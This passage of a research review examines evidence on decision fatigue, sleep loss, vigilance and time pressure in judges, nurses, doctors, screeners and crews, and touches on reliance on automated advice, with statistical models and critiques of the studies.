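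Meier and colleagues also provide rare evidence on whether the extra refusals were good decisions. If the order was random, prisoners heard early and late were equally likely to reoffend, apart from any effect of parole itself. The researchers therefore estimated that effect by comparing how many in each group later returned to prison. They found that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point reduced the chance of a return to prison by 2013 by 0.6 points. If the estimate is right, the late refusals didn't protect the public and may have led to more crime, but it depends on the same disputed assumption that the order was random.

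### American courtrooms

At an arraignment in the United States, a judge may release an arrested defendant or set bail until the next hearing. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) covers 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a large city between 2010 and 2015. The court had fixed meal times, so judges couldn't move a break to suit their cases, and defendants generally appeared in the order they were arrested.

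Release rates fell by almost 20 points between 9am and 11am, mostly because the mix of defendants, charges and lawyers changed during the morning. After adjusting for this, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated that release rates fell by about 6 points between 10am and 1pm, and by about 6 points between 6pm and 9.15pm in the evening shift. The adjusted rates hardly changed in the sessions after lunch and dinner.

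If food and rest restore a judge's mental resources, releases should jump after a meal, as they did in Israel. In this court, releases were only 0.5 points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3. The results for dinner were similar, though some judges seem to have worked through it. Releases also didn't keep falling in the afternoon, as they should have if lunch wasn't enough to undo the morning's fatigue. The 6-point fall may instead come from unrecorded differences between the cases.

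Shroff and Vamvourellis also checked whether judges agreed with prosecutors more often as a session went on, since agreeing might be the easy option, and found that they didn't. The test is imperfect because agreement may not be the default. Judges released more than 40% of the defendants for whom prosecutors wanted bail.

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found a larger change in the traffic courts of Pulaski County, Arkansas. At arraignments, judges dismissed around 30% of charges at the start of a session and under 18% at the end. Judges there confirm the charge by default, because they generally trust a police officer's evidence unless the case goes to trial. Court staff said the order of cases was random.

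The researchers found no such fall at trials, and fines didn't rise during a session either. They had expected trials to be different, because an arraignment typically takes about a minute, while a trial can last an hour or two and has higher stakes. But only 1,793 of the 16,513 charges that reached a hearing went to trial, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect at trial.

Meier and colleagues cite a study by Ori Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to grant applications they decided earlier in the day. Those judges decided no more than five cases a day, so the result may not be comparable with the finding that refusals become more common later in the day.

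### Why tiredness might favour the default

Danziger and colleagues interpreted their result through the theory of mental depletion. In this theory, self-control draws on a limited store, which effort uses up and rest, food or a better mood can refill. In a typical experiment on it, people do one demanding task and researchers check whether they do worse on the next.

The theory's best evidence has not held up well. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment on 2,142 people, and Glöckner reports that the combined effect was a d of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. An earlier meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished results put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. A day of hearings may tire people more than a laboratory task does, so these results don't rule out fatigue in judges, but they make depletion a poor explanation for a fall of 65 points.

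Rational inattention, a theory from economics, doesn't need a store that runs out. It starts from the idea that thinking takes effort, so people gather information only while they expect it to improve the decision enough to be worth the trouble. Tiredness makes each piece of information more costly. A tired person stops looking sooner and relies more on what they already believed. For a choice between several options, the model gives the probability of choosing option i:

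P(i) = pᵢe^(vᵢ/λ) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼe^(vⱼ/λ)

Here pᵢ is how often the person chooses option i across all cases, vᵢ is how good that option is in this case, and λ is the cost of information. The denominator adds up the same expression for every option, so the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, a nurse might tell 70% of callers to wait and send 30% to a doctor. For a caller who needs a doctor, being sent to one is worth two units more than being told to wait. If λ is 1, the nurse sends that caller to a doctor 76% of the time. If tiredness doubles λ to 2, the figure falls to 54%, because the nurse treats an unusual caller more like a usual one. This calculation holds the 70% and 30% fixed, though in the full model they would change too.

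The formula depends on v divided by λ, so higher stakes can make up for tiredness. If the theory is right, fatigue should matter most in quick decisions with little at stake, which fits the difference between arraignments and trials in Arkansas.

### Tired and fresh nurses on the same calls

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions on 231,076 calls from the public to 174 nurses at a Swedish telephone service. The nurses rated how urgently each patient needed to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The journal accepted the study plan before the researchers had access to the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

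The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating they most often gave for that type of call, such as chest pain. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because sending a patient to a doctor is the safe choice when a nurse doesn't want to ask more questions.

The main comparison was between morning-shift and afternoon-shift nurses from 1pm to 5pm on weekdays, when the shifts overlapped. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been there for 0.6 hours and had taken about four. The system gave incoming calls to whichever nurse was free, more or less at random, so both groups dealt with the same mix of patients.

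Another comparison covered busy periods before and after a break. It included only breaks of 8 to 40 minutes with at least five calls on each side, spaced no more than five minutes apart. These rules left a small part of the dataset, and the four main tests used between 2,779 and 9,648 calls each.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference when more tired (95% interval) | Evidence for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
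| End of shift against start | Personal default | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 to 1 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 to 1 |
| Before a break against after | Personal default | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 to 1 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 to 1 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.07 means the odds of a default rating were 7% higher among the more tired nurses. Before a break, both differences were in the opposite direction to the prediction.

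The last column gives Bayes factors, each of which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A factor of 22 to 1 means the observed urgency ratings were 22 times more likely if tiredness had no effect than if it raised them. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability that tiredness raised the ratings at 1 in 23, or about 4%.

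These ratios depend on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis is supposed to predict. Andersson and colleagues allowed for almost any size, including effects larger than the whole urgency scale, and a small observed difference is weak support for a hypothesis that broad. If the hypothesis instead predicts effects of around d = 0.2, a rough recalculation from the published estimate for the end-of-shift test of urgency reduces the ratio from 22:1 to about 1:1.

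The intervals are a safer guide. The researchers wanted to detect effects as small as a d of 0.2 or an odds ratio of 1.5. They chose this threshold because it was half the size of an effect in an earlier study of orthopaedic surgeons, who booked about 40% of their first patients for an operation and 20% of their last. All four intervals rule out effects as large as the threshold in the predicted direction, but they do not rule out a small effect, especially at the end of a shift.

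### How the clock can mislead

Andersson and colleagues had first explored a pilot dataset of 203,100 judgements. When they used time of day as a stand-in for tiredness, as many earlier researchers had, they found a pattern that looked like decision fatigue. They found it again in the main data, where nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8am, 19.3% at around 6pm and 21.1% at around midnight.

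But the people who call a helpline at midnight differ from those who call at 8am, because types of illness vary over the day and family doctors' surgeries close in the evening. When Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses at the same hour, the difference almost vanished. If they had known only the time of each call, they could in good faith have reported strong evidence of decision fatigue.

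In their own study, the researchers inferred breaks from pauses between calls, so they may have mistaken some paperwork for rest. Tiredness may have had less effect because nurses on the morning shift would normally have had a lunch break by the afternoon, and because software guided the nurses' questions. Nobody measured how tired the nurses felt, and a day shift is a much milder test than a night without sleep. The researchers also didn't know which ratings were right, so tired nurses could have overrated some patients and underrated others without changing the average.

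### Evidence that decisions do drift

A study of a similar service in Scotland, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), suggests the opposite. It covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses. The odds that a nurse would refer the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, and by an average of 49% from the end of one break to the start of the next.

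Time since the start of the shift made no significant difference in Scotland, which agrees with the Swedish comparison of shifts. The two studies conflict only over breaks. If some of the Swedish "breaks" were paperwork, the before-and-after comparison could have missed a real effect. In Scotland, the calls just before a break may have differed from those just after it. The studies also measured different outcomes, one a same-day referral and the other a rating on a five-point scale.

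Several studies have found that what doctors prescribe changes over the working day. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analysed 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian family doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients often ask for, such as antibiotics, because agreeing is easier than explaining a refusal. They also expected fewer prescriptions for preventive drugs, which a doctor has to remember and persuade the patient to take.

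With every 15 patients seen during the day, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7%. The odds fell by about 21% for statins, which reduce cholesterol, and by 25% for osteoporosis drugs. All three results were replicated in data from 2000 to 2003. Opioid prescriptions didn't change. Prescriptions for benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, fell when the researchers had expected them to rise, but this result wasn't replicated in the older data.

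These patterns fit decision fatigue, but patients don't arrive in random order. Someone with a sudden infection may get a late appointment at short notice, while someone who needs a routine cholesterol check books a morning slot weeks ahead. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex, but not for the reason for the visit.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) used records of about two million visits to Israeli military doctors and compared antibiotic prescriptions among patients with the same diagnosis. It found no consistent trend over the day in prescriptions for colds and similar infections, which went from 9.7% of patients at 8am to 8.8% at 4pm. X-ray referrals for back pain showed no consistent trend either. The evidence on antibiotics is mixed, because Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found in 2014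 that prescriptions rose over the day.

Other decisions by the military doctors did change during the day. They gave sick leave at 12.4% of visits at 8am and 8.0% at 4pm, while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. Gutman and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. But they compared hours of the day without adjusting for who came in at each hour, and soldiers who wake up too ill to work have good reason to see a doctor first thing in the morning.

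### Why the findings conflict

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, reviewed 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. There was a significant effect in 45% of the tests of decision fatigue. If decisions never changed over the working day and researchers reported every test, about 5% would be significant by chance. So decisions drift in many settings, or researchers have reported their results selectively, or both.

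The figure doesn't separate the effect of fatigue on the drift from that of a changing mix of patients. With millions of records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, while a small study that finds nothing may have missed a real effect. The count also gives a simple comparison of clock hours the same weight as a study in which tired and fresh staff handle the same cases.

Researchers also measure decision fatigue in different ways. Some count hours since the start of a shift, some count cases since the last break, and others use only the time of day. A nurse six hours into a shift who has just had lunch is tired by the first measure and fresh by the second. The review found that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

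The hypothesis is also compatible with many different behaviours in tired people. Researchers have interpreted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer statin prescriptions, fewer operations, more referrals and less sick leave as signs of fatigue, because each can be described as the easy option. Andersson and colleagues point out that such predictions are seldom obvious beforehand but are easy to rationalise afterwards. For example, they suggest that tired nurses might have shorter calls because they ask fewer questions, or longer ones because they think more slowly. In their own data, calls were slightly longer before a break and slightly shorter at the end of a shift.

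The results may conflict partly because the jobs differ. A judge who handles a plea a minute with little at stake may well start to rely on the default, while a nurse whose software prompts the next question may not. The Arkansas and Swedish results would then both be right. But nobody has compared tired and fresh judges on the same stream of cases, as Andersson and colleagues did with nurses.

Most of these studies also don't assess whether the later decisions were worse, which matters most for decision quality. A doctor who prescribes fewer sedatives in the afternoon may be making better decisions, whatever the cause. Of the studies described here, only Meier and colleagues' work on parole follows people afterwards to see how the decisions turned out.

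### Hungry judges and the case for AI

In debates about AI, defenders of risk-scoring programs often cite the parole study when critics worry that a program might be biased. They reply that human judges are no better, since judges' rulings depend on when they last ate. Chatziathanasiou found this reply in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces, and he argues that the study can't support it.

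One of his reasons is that it misdescribes the problem. If judges really refused almost everyone before lunch, almost any intervention would look like an improvement, and the software's risks would seem minor. He imagines Israeli legislators handing the decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study. They would have taken on new risks, such as judges trusting the program's recommendation too much, without fixing any problem they had shown to exist.

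His other reason is that exaggerating courts' failings damages the trust that judges need to stay independent. Far-right populists in Germany have already used the effect to call for harsher sentences and a "diet" for judges, meaning less funding.

Chatziathanasiou goes too far when he concludes that "there is no 'hungry judge' effect". The objections he relies on show that the original estimate was unreliable, not that the true effect is zero, and the newer parole data suggest that a smaller effect may be real. He accepts that judges can be biased and that software may sometimes help them. Even a large effect of hearing order would be evidence only that the judges were inconsistent. Finding out whether a particular program would make better decisions requires testing that program.

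## Experiments on sleep, long watches and time limits

Court and clinic records seldom show how tired or rushed a decision-maker was, so researchers have to infer this from the time. Experimenters can control fatigue and time pressure by limiting sleep, lengthening a watch or cutting the time allowed for an answer. In the laboratory, each of these usually makes people less accurate. Hospital trials have had more mixed results, partly because a new rota also changes how many patients each doctor has and how often doctors hand patients over.

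### Two weeks of short nights

In two laboratory experiments with 48 healthy adults, researchers gave some participants four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights and kept others awake for three nights in a row. Those on four or six hours got steadily worse at every cognitive task. By the end, they did as badly as people who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep.

Lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, about 2.2 hours over that threshold, which adds up to about 30 hours over two weeks.

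The participants seemed largely unaware of the decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first few days and then barely changed, while their performance kept falling. If an organisation relies on reviewers to say when they are too tired to work, it will therefore miss some cases.

Banks and Dinges review similar research in *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* and also estimate that several days of short sleep have the same effect as one to three nights without sleep. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people on five hours a night accumulated lapses more than twice as fast in the second week as in the first, while people on 6.5 hours got worse at about the same rate in both weeks.

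The evidence that sleep loss worsens decisions is weaker than the evidence that it slows reactions. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of 25 articles, reports that 16 found worse decisions after sleep loss. In some of them, several short nights impaired decisions more than one night without sleep. But in *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction*, adolescents who slept for 6.1 hours felt sleepier than those who slept for 8.9, yet their choices about risk changed little. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* points out that sleep loss doesn't affect all mental processes equally. A tired reviewer may overlook a line in a file and still weigh the facts they did notice much as usual.

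### Shorter shifts for trainee doctors

Hospitals have long expected trainee doctors to work through the night and into the next day. In two intensive-care units at a Boston hospital, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, tested shorter shifts for interns, who are doctors in their first year of training. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted 24 hours or more, while the new one limited shifts to about 16 hours. Each intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new schedule in the other, with the units assigned at random.

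Doctors working for the researchers followed the interns day and night and noted anything that looked like a mistake. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule the intern was on, then judged each incident. They counted an error as serious if it harmed the patient or could easily have. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, a fall of 26%. Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3.

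Sixteen years later, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues repeated the test in six American children's intensive-care units (*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, 2020). Each unit spent eight months on each schedule, in random order. This time, errors were more common on the schedule without the long shifts.

| | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
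| **2004 trial:** serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Interns sharing the work | 3 | 4 |
| **2020 trial:** serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Patients per trainee doctor | 6.7 | 8.8 |

After adjustment for differences between hospitals and periods, the error rate in 2020 was 53% higher on the shorter shifts (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). Tiredness can't easily explain this, because the doctors slept almost four hours more a week on the new schedule and did better on tests of alertness. They slept less than four hours in 9% of 24-hour periods, compared with 25% on the old schedule.

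Staffing is a better explanation, because shorter shifts leave gaps in the rota. The Boston hospital filled them with a fourth intern, but in the 2020 trial each hospital made its own arrangements and the average doctor ended up with 31% more patients. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* describes one unit with four or five patients per doctor and another that had 10 even before the change. Errors rose at the three hospitals with the heaviest initial workloads and fell at the one with the lightest.

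Landrigan and colleagues tried to adjust for workload statistically, but the result depended on how they did it. When they treated the number of patients per doctor as a continuous quantity, shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%. When they divided the workloads into four groups, the apparent cut was 26%, and with three groups errors appeared to rise by 32%. The adjusted results estimate what shorter shifts would do if hospitals hired enough doctors to cover them, while the unadjusted result shows what happened when these hospitals introduced shorter shifts.

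The other common explanation is handovers. A doctor who has watched a patient all day knows things that aren't in the notes, and the doctor who takes over at night has to decide without them. In the 2004 trial, interns on the shorter shifts overlapped for an hour in the evening and handed over under a senior doctor's supervision. In the 2020 trial, handovers became more frequent at all six hospitals, but only three had more errors and one had far fewer. More handovers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though some hospitals may have managed them better than others.

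Other trials have found little difference. Landrigan and colleagues report that FIRST, in surgical training programmes, and iCOMPARE, in general medicine, found no difference in deaths between strict limits on shifts and more flexible rules. They think iCOMPARE was too small to settle the matter. In intensive care, Parshuram and colleagues found no difference in adverse events between schedules of 12, 16 and 24 hours, according to the French staffing guidance *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*. In 2011, American regulators stopped first-year trainees from working more than 16 hours at a stretch. After FIRST, they went back to allowing 24 to 28 hours.

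Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, reviewed 108 studies. In the 25 studies they could pool on deaths within 30 days, nearly all observational, shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of dying. The two randomised trials among them showed no benefit, with a risk ratio of 1.02 (1.00 to 1.05). Many of the observational studies compared the years before and after a reform, and medicine improved in the meantime. When the reviewers dropped studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit outside surgery disappeared.

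The trials also measured different things. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues that researchers should distinguish errors that have no consequences from actual harm to patients. The 2004 trial found no significant difference in preventable injuries, but it had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors intercept many of a tired trainee's mistakes, so death rates can stay the same while the trainee's own decisions get worse.

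### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more aircraft and submarines as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Air force observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours. About a dozen times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they saw this happen. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, with little further change.

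Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement: people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. The clock was an especially harsh test because each signal vanished at once and observers couldn't slow the pointer or look again.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been working. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured this "low-prevalence effect" by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

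A higher threshold for raising an alarm could make a reviewer catch fewer positives, even if the reviewer's ability to tell positives from negatives (d′) stayed the same. If a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the best threshold catches 84% of positives when half the cases are positive. When only 1% are positive, most alarms at that threshold would be false, so the reviewer should demand much stronger evidence. The best threshold then catches only about 10% of positives. If the reviewer considered a missed tumour 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would again catch 84%.

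In Wolfe's multiple-decision model, people also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Some misses may also be slips that happen because answering "no" has become automatic. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses on rare targets went away. Michael Van Wert and colleagues then used harder images and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

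A person who checks the output of an accurate machine is also looking for something rare. As the machine improves, the reviewer sees fewer mistakes and may miss a larger share of those that remain.

### A million mammograms in two directions

Readers in breast screening work long sessions and find cancer in fewer than one in 100 women. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order. If both tire as they work through a batch, both will be least alert for the women at the end. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple remedy in which the second reader went through the batch backwards, so that at least one reader would be fresh for every woman.

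The trial randomised 37,724 batches at 46 screening centres to be read in either opposite orders or the same order, and the analysis covered 1,194,147 women. Records from eight centres had suggested that using opposite orders would find one more cancer per 2,000 women, a gain of 0.05 percentage points. The trial found no detectable difference, with cancer found in 0.88% of women when readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, excludes the expected gain. Readers also disagreed with each other about equally often in both groups.

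In most centres, second readers could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit. But the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed the first decision. A more serious limit is that a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so many sessions may have ended before the vigilance decrement fully developed.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, dealt with this by analysing longer sessions from the same trial, in which readers went from one batch to the next. They also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of a clear result, to estimate how many the readers had missed. The share of cancers that readers caught didn't fall over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours.

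Readers sped up during a session, from an average of 73.7 seconds on each woman's images at the start to 55.1 seconds by the 200th. The share of women they recalled for further tests also fell, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the end. That is 142 fewer recalls per 10,000 women, with no measurable drop in cancers detected. Recalls fell in the same way whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women can't explain the fall.

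Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the pattern to readers raising their threshold for recall during the session. At the start, readers recall women on very slight signs, so becoming stricter mostly removes false alarms. In a programme with a different starting threshold, the same shift could lead to deaths. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detection fell slightly over the first 100 cases, by about 0.2 per 1,000 women, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000.

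The readers also chose when to stop. Tired readers could take a break, so the longest sessions may come from readers who still felt alert. The data don't show what would have happened if a manager had made everyone read 200 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers set their own sessions, but they don't assume that their result applies to other jobs.

Evidence from other workplaces is scarce. The same team counted 608 publications on the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four earlier studies of people at work, including the Norwegian one. In another, airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated weapons as colleagues on 20-minute shifts, but their detection fell over time when the bags came quickly.

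### How a deadline costs accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off and often explain it with an evidence-accumulation model.

Suppose a border officer is deciding whether a passport photograph shows the traveller. The officer keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. Evidence for the right answer moves it up, and misleading evidence moves it down. On average it drifts upwards at a speed v, because the faces do contain useful information, but random noise of size s makes it wander. The officer answers when the total reaches one of two bounds, a for the right answer and −a for the wrong one. The chance of being right is:

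P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

If v, s and a all equal 1, the exponent is −2. Since e^(−2) is about 0.135, the chance of being right is 1 ÷ 1.135, or 88%. If there is a queue and the officer settles for half as much evidence, a falls to 0.5 and the exponent becomes −1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.368, the chance of being right falls to 1 ÷ 1.368, or 73%.

In return, the officer's average decision time falls by about 70%, from 0.76 to 0.23 units. This average is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²), where tanh is a standard function that levels off at 1. Extra time brings diminishing returns. If the officer instead doubles a to 2, accuracy rises to 98%, but decisions take two and a half times as long on average as when a was 1.

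Poorer evidence, unlike haste, makes decisions slower as well as less accurate. If tiredness halves v and leaves a at 1, accuracy again falls to 73%. To get back to 88%, the tired officer would have to double a and spend four times as long on each traveller as a fresh one. A supervisor who sees only the error rate can't tell whether the officer is tired or rushed, and relaxing the deadline restores accuracy at a fresh officer's usual pace only if the officer is rushed.

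The model also suggests why people in a hurry might lean more on a machine. Suppose its advice gives one answer a head start by moving the starting point 0.25 towards it:

| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient officer (a = 1) | 88% right | 94% right | 79% right |
| Hurried officer (a = 0.5) | 73% right | 90% right | 46% right |

The same nudge moves the hurried officer half the distance to the nearer bound instead of a quarter, so it helps more when the machine is right and does more harm when it is wrong.

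### Matching faces against the clock

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested both parts of this prediction. They recruited 129 American adults online and showed each of them 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces, half of which showed the same person twice. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After it disappeared, participants said whether the faces matched and how sure they were. They then saw a facial recognition system's verdict and gave a final answer.

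The researchers had told everyone, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3% of the time. They built it from a real program that got every pair right, then reversed the program's answers on the six pairs where its decision was closest. The resulting system made two errors at each viewing time.

| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Relative fall in accuracy when the machine was wrong |
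|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

The figures before advice are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. Advice helped at every viewing time, and most at 2 seconds. It added about 15 points there and 12 at 10 seconds, a statistically significant difference. Participants also changed their answers between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of pairs after the shortest viewing, compared with 14.8% after the longest. Their first answers were worse after the shortest viewing, so they had more to correct.

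On the pairs the machine got wrong, participants did worse after advice than before. The drop looked larger at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Each participant saw only two such pairs at each viewing time, and so could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that time pressure makes people accept more machine errors, but it was too small to rule this out.

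Participants would have made fewer errors if they had copied the machine every time. About 2,120 of their 10,062 final answers were wrong, and the machine's errors can account for at most 774 of those. Participants therefore gave a wrong final answer on at least 1,349 of the 9,288 pairs that the machine had judged correctly, a wrongful override rate of at least 14.5%.

Participants also relied more on the machine when they were less confident. When the machine was wrong, they switched to its answer on 33% of the pairs where they had called their first answer a guess, but on only 7% of those where they had said they were definitely right. Time pressure could therefore increase reliance by leaving people less sure of what they saw.

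Participants were members of the public and probably had no professional experience of matching faces. Experience would not necessarily have helped, because passport staff often do no better than novices. Highly trained facial examiners do perform better than novices, but in an earlier study that Hua and colleagues cite, even they did worse when they had 2 seconds to look instead of 30.

The experiment also limited how long people could look at the faces but not how long they could think. A border officer with a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger can look back at the photograph, but has to fit several checks into that time. Impostors are also rare at a real border, so the low-prevalence effect would add to any effect of time pressure. The result is less certain than it seems from the p-values, because the team found the same pattern but no significant effects in an earlier version with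 an easier set of faces.

### The *Vincennes* and Stanislav Petrov

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from an airport in Iran and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and radioed warnings but got no answer. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles and destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

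The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them. The navy's investigators found that he had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. They concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread accurate data.

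Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, but that he expected a real attack to involve many more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radar showed nothing.

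The Petrov and *Vincennes* cases can't support general claims, though people often cite the first as proof that a human must stay in the loop and the second as proof that people fail under pressure. Petrov and Rogers both had minutes to decide, so time pressure alone can't explain why one was right and the other wrong. They also started with different expectations, as Rogers was already in a gun battle and Petrov had reasons to think that a real attack would look different.

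The outcomes are weak evidence of whether either man's threshold was a good one. Fourteen months before the *Vincennes* fired, an Iraqi jet hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired at the jet. A captain who always waits for more evidence will avoid shooting down airliners but will sometimes lose his ship. To choose between policies, a navy would need to know how often approaching aircraft turn out to be hostile and how often crews misidentify them. It can't learn those rates from a single incident.

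No one can rerun the events with more time or with someone else on duty. Petrov was passing information to commanders, not deciding whether to launch, and the commanders might have doubted the warning themselves.

### When fast decisions are good ones

Some experienced people do decide well at speed. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed American fire commanders about difficult fires. For about 80% of the decisions they discussed, the commanders said they had recognised the kind of fire, thought of one suitable action and taken it, without comparing options. But the commanders were recalling their own successes and failures, and nobody tested whether slower decisions would have been better.

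Chess allows a stricter test because analysts can judge each move. In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall found that very fast games hardly reduced the quality of masters' moves, while weaker players' moves got clearly worse. But Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later checked grandmasters' games with a computer and found that they made serious mistakes more often in rapid games than in slow ones.

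The effect of hurrying on doctors' diagnoses depends on the kind of hurry. In 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some trainee doctors to diagnose written cases quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case, but both groups got about 45% right. Two years later, Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues repeatedly told one group of trainees that they were behind schedule. Those trainees made 37% more errors than a group under no such pressure. Doctors in the first experiment could still slow down when a case needed it, whereas the pressured trainees in the second were made anxious about time on every case.

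In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out two conditions for trusting it. The work must offer reliable cues to the right answer, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. The mammogram readers come close to meeting both. They each read at least 5,000 cases a year, learn which recalled women had cancer and regularly review cancers that screening missed. That may be why they could speed up without missing more cancers. A doctor who signs insurance refusals may handle far more cases, but learns of a mistake only if the patient appeals and somebody tells the doctor the result.

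## Accident investigations, simulators and experiments on status

A rested, unhurried team can still make a bad decision if the person who notices a mistake keeps quiet. On 27 January 2009, an Empire Airlines cargo plane was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in icy conditions when its wing flaps failed to extend properly. The pilots had been trained to go around (break off the landing and climb away) in this situation. The first officer, who was flying, asked the captain whether she should. He dismissed the idea, took the controls at 700 feet and continued the landing. The plane stalled and crashed short of the runway, but both pilots survived.

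The captain had 13,935 flying hours, and colleagues called him a "guru", according to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. The first officer had 2,109 hours. She told investigators she had trusted him to have a good reason, and had phrased her suggestion as a question to avoid "stepping on toes". She was still worried after he took over, but said nothing more and didn't know why she hadn't.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the first officer's silence on a steep authority gradient, the difference in rank between team members that affects who speaks and who is listened to. Rank may have mattered in three ways on that flight. The first officer kept a worry to herself, the captain dismissed her advice, and she trusted his judgement more because of his reputation.

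### Power and status

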